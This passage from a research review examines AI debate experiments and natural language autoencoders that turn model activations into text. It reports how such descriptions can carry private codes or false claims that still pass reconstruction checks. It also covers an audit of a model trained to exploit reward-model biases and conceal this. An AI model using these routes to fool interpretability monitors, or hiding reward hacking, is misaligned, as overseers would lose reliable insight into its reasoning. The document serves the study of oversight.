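The debaters' skill may explain more. In Michael and colleagues' debates, 35% of the material GPT-4 quoted repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for people. Judges rated GPT-4 1.6 out of 5 for engaging with its opponent and rated people 2.5. Khan and colleagues instead generated 16 versions of each speech and used the one that another model rated most persuasive.

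Both studies also marked which quotations came from the story. Khan and colleagues limit their conclusions to set-ups that do this, since a debater could otherwise invent a story in which its answer was right. When their human judges chose the wrong side, the most common cause was a weak case for the right answer, usually because the debater had picked poor quotations.

Michael and colleagues examined why their judges reached wrong verdicts. In 46% of the wrongly judged debates, the honest debater had left out important evidence, and in 38% the judge had missed a clear argument. Superficial behaviour was a cause in 13%, and rhetoric or style in 8%. Some mistakes had more than one cause. This suggests that content mattered more than style, but the analysis covers only wrong verdicts, so it leaves out judges who were right for a poor reason.

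### Beliefs, rhetoric and speaking order

Judges in the reading-comprehension studies had no strong opinions about the stories. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) studied 507 people who did have a view. The debates were about little-known scientific and technological developments, and participants were chosen so that about half began with a false general belief about the topic. Each person picked an answer before and after reading. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy.

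Probably only part of the rise is due to the arguments. The debate group started below 50%, so random changes of mind would also have raised its score. The two groups finished about 9 points apart, less than the 16-point rise.

Model judges varied more. Carro and colleagues instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold either a true or a false general belief. After debates, its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with the true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with the false one. These changes are small, but both moved the judge towards its assigned belief. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with a false belief rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. Because these beliefs came from an instruction, a model that sticks to them may simply be following it.

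Carro and colleagues did not tell their debaters what the judge believed, but *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) told its debaters to keep the judge's persona in mind and use it to their advantage. A debater who does this well may win by making an answer fit what the judge already thinks.

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of rhetoric most directly, in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. They had models debate four detective stories, with one side accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. They then rewrote one side's speeches to repeat early information, include logical fallacies, use jargon or run longer. Each of 369 people judged one debate. The rewriting moved verdicts towards the altered side by 8.6 percentage points, whether or not that side was right. The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1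 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own.

This may not be the normal effect of rhetoric, for two reasons. Liu and colleagues kept a rewritten debate only if it moved at least one of six model judges in the intended direction and none in the opposite direction. The longer speeches also contained an extra supporting reason that a sensible judge might have considered.

People were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Speaking order may not explain this 22-point gap, because each story used only one order. Two stories were compared with two others, and one pair may just have been harder.

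People who cited physical evidence to explain their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for people who gave other explanations. This fits the idea that paying attention to evidence helps, but better judges may have been more likely to look for it.

### Is it enough to recognise the better evidence?

A judge who picks the side with better evidence and ignores the replies may be using debate as intended. If the question is why a family is travelling, a passage in which a character states the family's plans is a reason to believe an answer, and the opponent's job is to make sure the judge sees it. In consultancy, where there is no opponent, judges can miss such evidence. In 52% of the human consultancies that judges got wrong in Michael and colleagues' study, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Human consultants also quoted more of the story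 per round than human debaters did, yet their judges did worse, so the amount of quotation evidently wasn't what helped judges in debates.

This is a good defence of a judge who reads the evidence, but it does not cover one who only notices which side has more of it. Suppose the true side has more to quote on 80 of 100 questions. A judge who counts quotations will be right on only those 80. If debaters then train to win, the false side will learn to quote more, and the judge's accuracy will fall even if no argument has improved.

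The defence is also weaker where the judge can already see everything, as with the programs and puzzles. The critic has no hidden passage to reveal and must show what is wrong with the solution. In one of Elasky and colleagues' trial debates on mathematics, the critic accepted the crucial step of a proof without checking it, and the final answer happened to be right. A judge who agreed would have been correct even though no one had tested the argument. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* tries to avoid this by accepting a claim only after it passes a series of checks, each with a limited chance of letting a false claim through.

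### Controls that would separate the explanations

Researchers could change one part of a debate at a time and have new judges read each version. The table shows what to expect from a judge who needs the transcript to reach the right answer.

| Change to the debate | If the judge follows the reasons | If the judge relies on something else |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the quotations and remove the arguments | Accuracy falls where the quotations need explaining | No change for a judge who uses only quotations |
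| Replace the quotations with irrelevant ones of equal length | Accuracy falls | No change for a judge who counts quotations |
| Reduce the critic's opening to "agree" or "disagree" | Accuracy falls | No change for a judge who copies the critic |
| Replace the rebuttals with rebuttals from another debate | Accuracy falls if the rebuttals helped | No change for a judge who ignores them |
| Reverse the speaking order | Same answer | A judge who favours the first speaker switches |
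| Swap the sides the debaters defend | Same answer | A judge who favours one debater's style switches |

The reading-comprehension results don't show whether debate only brings out evidence or also helps a judge interpret it. Giving judges the quotations without the arguments would test this. If accuracy stayed at 77%, debate would still be useful for finding passages, but the speeches around them would be unnecessary.

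Khan and colleagues had each model in a pair argue for both answers. They found that the same model was more persuasive when it defended the right answer, and this advantage grew as models became more persuasive overall. A preference for one model's style can't explain this result, but better reasons, better quotations or a more confident tone could.

Each of these tests also needs the judge's answer from before the debate. Without it, a judge who could have solved the problem alone would look like one who ignores the arguments, because that judge will give the right answer under all six changes.

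## Can a description of a model's internal state pass its test without being true?

A debater chooses what to tell the judge, and a model can leave things out of its reasoning trace. Researchers can instead look at the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. Probes and the logit lens give only narrow readings of these numbers, such as a score for one property that researchers chose in advance. In activation verbalisation, a second language model describes an activation in ordinary sentences. The description can mention something researchers didn't think to ask about, but it will be fluent whether or not it is true.

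### From activation to text and back

There is no answer key for what an activation contains, so researchers can't grade descriptions directly. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use an indirect test: if a description captures an activation, another model should be able to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Their natural language autoencoder (NLA), developed at the AI company Anthropic, trains two models together:

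1. Researchers run text through the model they want to study and record its activation at one layer and one token.
2. The verbaliser, a copy of that model, receives the activation in place of a word and writes a few short paragraphs about it.
3. The reconstructor, another copy that stops at the same layer, reads only the description and estimates the activation.
4. The verbaliser earns more reward the smaller the squared error between the estimate and the original. The reconstructor learns from the same error.

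The usual score is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstructions) / (average squared error from always guessing the mean activation).

If always guessing the mean gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstructions give 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15 / 0.5 = 0.7. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report values of about 0.6 to 0.8 for three Claude models.

This reward does not require readable English. Untrained copies of the model wrote nonsense because they had never received an activation as a word. The researchers therefore first fine-tuned both copies on summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 listed what a model must be "thinking about" at a given point in a text. This alone brought the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4. During the main training, a penalty applied if the verbaliser's word probabilities moved far from those it had after fine-tuning. In some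 early runs without the initial fine-tuning, the text became garbled while the FVE still rose.

The readable style therefore comes from the fine-tuning and the penalty, not from the reconstruction test. The researchers also looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on the words' ordinary meaning.

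The descriptions have already helped researchers find faulty training data. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In five such conversations, the descriptions mentioned the language of the answer well before the model used it. This led the researchers to suspect the training data, where they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

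But the descriptions also contain invented details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text did not mention.

### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a description can pass the reconstruction test just by identifying the activation. In their invented example, a description links a state to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. Those words may be enough to reconstruct the activation. If so, removing the claim about bad news would not change the score, and neither would replacing it with a false one, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class.

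The same could happen with the system that answers the marble question by picking the wordiest option. Suppose a description of its activation just before it answers reads, "Question about sinking in water; the answer will be the glass marble; the model is comparing densities." The first two parts are true and help to identify the activation. The third is false, but because texts about sinking often mention density, it might bring the reconstruction closer to the activation than a true claim about counting words would.

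Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication*, proves a more general result. Let V(h) be the verbaliser's text for activation h, and let R be the reconstructor. Let s be any rule that exchanges texts one for one, such as swapping "marble" and "cork" wherever they occur. Suppose the verbaliser applies s to everything it writes and the reconstructor undoes s before reading. The rebuilt activation is then

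R(s⁻¹(s(V(h)))) = R(V(h)),

which is the same as before. The reconstruction score does not change, but a person now reads that the system is about to answer "cork". No reconstruction score, however high, can therefore guarantee that a reader will learn the truth from the descriptions.

The proof shows only that a swap like this one is possible, and the initial fine-tuning makes it unlikely in training. Denamganaï cites an experiment by Zhang and Turner, who fine-tuned an NLA on implausible descriptions before the main training. Its final FVE was 0.68, compared with 0.70 for an ordinary NLA, but a model judge found only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% of the ordinary NLA's.

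### Making single claims false

If the reconstruction depends on true claims, making one false should make it worse. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims, deleting a true claim increased the error more than deleting a false one. But deleting a false claim related to the text increased the error more than deleting an unrelated false claim. The results were too noisy to show whether any particular claim was true.

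In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) took descriptions from an NLA that Anthropic had released for Qwen2.5-7B and replaced 1,517 specific claims, one at a time, with false alternatives. The original descriptions scored 0.84, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect reconstruction. Only about 2% of the replacements lowered the score noticeably. Paraphrasing also had little effect, but hiding the content words made the score collapse. The reconstruction therefore depends on the description's general subject and hardly at all on its particular facts.

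The 2% is a lower bound because the method is not very sensitive. In a control, it recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Many of the specific facts may also be missing from the activation, because simple probes recovered them about a third as well as they recovered the general subject. The verbaliser may therefore be filling gaps with guesses.

Dingeto also trained small NLAs on artificial stories in which the truth of every claim was known. In all five runs, the verbaliser and reconstructor developed a private code, much as jointly trained selectors and predictors do with highlights. The reconstruction depended on particular words even though what they stated was false. With a reconstructor that had not trained with that verbaliser, the share of claims in the coded positions that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims still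 affected it.

False claims are common in the released NLAs. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) had a language model check each claim against the text the studied model had read. Across four released NLAs, the text contradicted or failed to support 76% to 93% of claims. One text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description contained the names Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell instead. Two of the invented surnames resemble the real one, which may be why they helped the reconstructor.

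These percentages do not measure how often the descriptions are wrong about the model, because a correct claim about something the model had inferred but the text did not state would count as unsupported. The descriptions were also informative enough that a judge who read only the description picked the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs for three open-weight models and found that unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate of false claims in their Claude NLAs. The two studies used different models and judges, but better reconstruction did not make the claims more accurate in either study.

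### Telling a true account from a close rival

A checker can tolerate false details in a description that still helps separate true accounts from false ones. Denamganaï tested this on 96 conversations with Qwen2.5-7B and 93 with Gemma-3-12B. For each conversation, a language model wrote a short true account, then up to eight altered versions that changed one or two of its claims. A judge had to pick the true account after reading either the NLA's description or the conversation itself.

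A judge can rule out rivals by their wording alone, so Denamganaï also measured the judge's score with a description from another conversation. The gain is calculated like the normalised simulatability gain, but with that score as the baseline.

For Qwen, the judge scored 0.615 with the right description and 0.563 with the wrong one, a gain of 12%. For Gemma, the gain was about 25%. The ceiling, measured with a judge who read the conversation, was a gain of almost 100% for both models. It was that high partly because Denamganaï had kept only rivals that another judge could reject by reading the conversation.

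The descriptions were much better at showing which conversation an activation came from. When the alternatives were accounts of other conversations, the judge reading Qwen's descriptions scored 0.857. One would expect this difference from training that rewards a description for leading back to one activation and never requires it to rule out a similar but false account.

A private code does not explain the weak results, because a reconstructor from Gemma's NLA, used as a judge, did as well with Qwen's descriptions as Qwen's own reconstructor. Other ways of reading activations did no better. For Gemma, a judge gained 19% from an Activation Oracle, a model trained to answer questions about activations, though Denamganaï gave the oracle only the general request "Describe this text." A judge gained at most 7% from the logit lens.

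In a second experiment, Denamganaï asked whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer to a multiple-choice question. This can't be determined from the conversation alone, so a description of the activation could add information. A probe trained on labelled examples predicted it from the activation with an AUC of 0.72 to 0.73 for Qwen and 0.76 to 0.87 for Gemma, yet none of the 1,095 descriptions mentioned a hint. Denamganaï examined only one token in each prompt, and a description from another token might have mentioned it.

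### Longer training and better recipes

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested NLAs for Qwen3-8B on tasks closer to a real audit. In one, the first 30 of 31 questions had the correct option marked with a black square, and the last had a wrong option marked. When the model got the last question wrong, a judge used the NLA's description to decide whether the mark had misled it. Scores on this task did not improve after the first 100 rounds of training, or with any of Bazzani and Mossing's changes to the method.

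They suggest that the activations may not contain the information, and cite Karvonen and colleagues' finding that NLAs did not help predict whether editing a prompt would change a model's behaviour. But Denamganaï's probe found similar information in two other models, so missing information may not be the whole explanation.

After the first 100 rounds of training, the descriptions became less likely to reveal how the model had solved a mathematics problem or when someone had written a passage of prose, even though reconstruction of the activation kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing think training may replace details useful to an auditor with details more useful for rebuilding the activation.

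Their improved NLA reads activations from 28 layers instead of one, along with a summary of activations from earlier in the text. For the last 50 rounds of training, a language model rewards true claims about the text and penalises false ones. The improved NLA did better on most tests, and its claims about the text became substantially more accurate. When the researchers applied the truth reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and heavily hedged. The reward covers only claims checkable against the text, so it may do little to make claims about the model's reasoning more accurate.

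Lek and colleagues changed the reconstruction test instead. Suppose an activation can point up, down, left or right with equal probability. A description that narrows this to "left or right" is informative, but the average of the two remaining directions is still zero, so the reconstructor's best guess is no closer than before and the verbaliser gets no reward. In their Flow-NLA, the reconstructor also receives a noisy copy of the activation and must remove the noise, so it helps to know that the activation can't point up. On three models, Flow-NLA kept most of the gain in useful information while slowing the growth of unsupported claims. It still rewards text for predicting the activation, whether or not the text is true.

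### Training the model to be decodable

Dingeto's remedy changes the model under study instead of the verbaliser. The method, RECAP, adds simple predictors to one of the model's layers while the model trains. Each predictor has to read some chosen content, such as whether a particular word occurred recently, from the activation. The model then minimises

language-modelling loss + w × predictors' loss,

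where w sets how much the predictors matter. This pushes the model to store the chosen content in a form that a simple probe can read. A new probe, which played no part in the training, then tests whether it worked.

On the artificial stories, new NLAs trained on RECAP models almost always described the chosen content correctly, and no private codes appeared. The table shows results for Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on ordinary text.

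| | Ordinary training | RECAP |
|---|---|---|
| AUC of a new probe on the chosen words | 0.77–0.80 | 0.95–1.00 |
| Words stated by the NLA that were really in the text | 6% | 44% |
| AUC of a probe separating the NLA's true claims from its false ones | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| The same, when an adversary picks lies that keep the reconstruction score high | 0.51 | 0.95 |

More than half of the words the NLA stated were still wrong, so its descriptions remained much less reliable than the probe. A checker could use the NLA to suggest claims and the probe to test them. The adversary's lies avoided about 87% of the drop in reconstruction score that a lie normally causes, so a checker relying on the score alone would have missed most of them.

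RECAP protects only content that developers choose in advance. When tested on words the developers had not chosen, the RECAP model was no easier to check than the ordinary one. The benefit also disappears within a few hundred steps of further training unless the predictors stay in place. The probe shows that the model stores the chosen content, but not whether the model uses it. When Dingeto replaced the activation containing that content, the model's behaviour hardly changed.

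### What the input text already reveals

A description can be true and still give a checker no new information. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2026, first released in 2025), Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues examined two methods older than NLAs. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a language model without further training. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains a model to answer questions about activations. Earlier work had tested both on simple facts. For example, the studied model reads some text about the United States, and the verbaliser must name the country's currency from the activations.

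Li and colleagues added an input-only baseline, in which the same kind of language model received the original text and the question but no activations. The table shows average accuracy over six sets of facts.

| What the answering model received | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One activation (Patchscopes) | 38% | 27% |
| Activations for the whole text (LIT) | 64% | 61% |
| The text itself | 64% | 68% |

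A correct answer in these tests therefore does not show that the verbaliser learned anything about the studied model beyond the text that model had read. In a follow-up, Li and colleagues trained a model to recover the input text from the activations, then answered the questions from the recovered text. This worked about as well as LIT on most of the tasks. A verbaliser could do the same implicitly, by working out the text and answering from its own knowledge. When Li and colleagues gave the verbaliser knowledge that the studied model lacked, its answers often reflected that knowledge.

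Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a model given the full input would probably do well on their main tests too. Bazzani and Mossing looked for cases where it would not. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age, the period of a book and an essay writer's native language. For almost every wording of the question, it was more accurate with NLA descriptions of its own activations than with the text. The descriptions evidently contained information that the model had encoded but could not report. Claude Opus 4.8, however, was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone, so whether a description beats the input-only baseline depends on which model reads the input.

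An audit by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues is the clearest case where the input is not enough. The model they audited had learned from invented documents about a fictional research paper, which listed biases supposedly shared by the systems that score AI answers. Further training taught the model to exploit those biases and hide this. An investigating agent with an NLA could identify this training as the cause of the model's behavior without seeing the training data, but agents with other tools did not do so reliably.

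But the verbaliser had started as a copy of the audited model, so it had learned from the same documents. It may have recalled their content instead of reading it from the activation. An auditor looking for hidden knowledge can use the description either way, since the copy got that knowledge from the audited model. But a checker who wants to know what the model was computing when it gave a particular answer needs a description that comes from the activation.

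### Reading for themes and intervening

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading descriptions for themes rather than trusting single claims, and giving more weight to claims that recur over several tokens. Their checks support this advice, because broad claims about a text were right more often than specific ones, and recurring claims were right more often than isolated ones. They treat what they find in the descriptions as a hypothesis to test by other means.

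One test is to change the model's internal state and see whether its behaviour changes as the description implies. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme whose first line ended in "grab it". The NLA's descriptions at the end of that line suggested the model already planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers edited a description, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activation. When the change was strong enough, the model stopped using "rabbit" and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house". The intervention succeeded only about half the time.

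Adding a "mouse" direction might just make the word "mouse" more likely, whatever the model had planned. A second experiment avoids this problem. A user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and Claude usually gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and altered the activation to match. Claude then gave odd numbers more often, although the edit had not mentioned them, and the effect was larger than with a random change. However, the behaviour depended on small details of the set-up, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Claude's public interface.

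Šekrst and Geld accept that these interventions show a causal link but question what it proves. The altered state might be a belief about the reward, a record of the instructions or a tendency towards even numbers, and all three could respond in the same way. Šekrst and Geld would still prefer intervention to reconstruction as a test, because intervention can expose a wrong explanation. In the marble example, researchers could change the part of the activation that represents the length of each option. If the answer changed, that would be evidence against the claim that the system was comparing densities, even if that claim had helped the reconstruction.

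The defence is weakest for states that nobody can confirm independently, such as whether a model believes it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues counted how often descriptions mentioned a test. The count was higher for test conversations than for real use, and it tended to fall when they made test prompts more realistic. It also rose and fell when they altered the model's internal representation of being tested. This is good evidence that the descriptions track something relevant. But as Šekrst and Geld point out, a state that only reflected how artificial a prompt looked would produce the same pattern.

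Anthropic's public announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), is worded less cautiously than the technical paper and describes the method as turning Claude's "thoughts into text". Šekrst and Geld worry that a regulator who reads this will treat a description as testimony, or take the lack of a worrying one as proof that nothing is wrong. Researchers can check a description of a hidden goal against the truth only when they planted the goal themselves, as in the audit.
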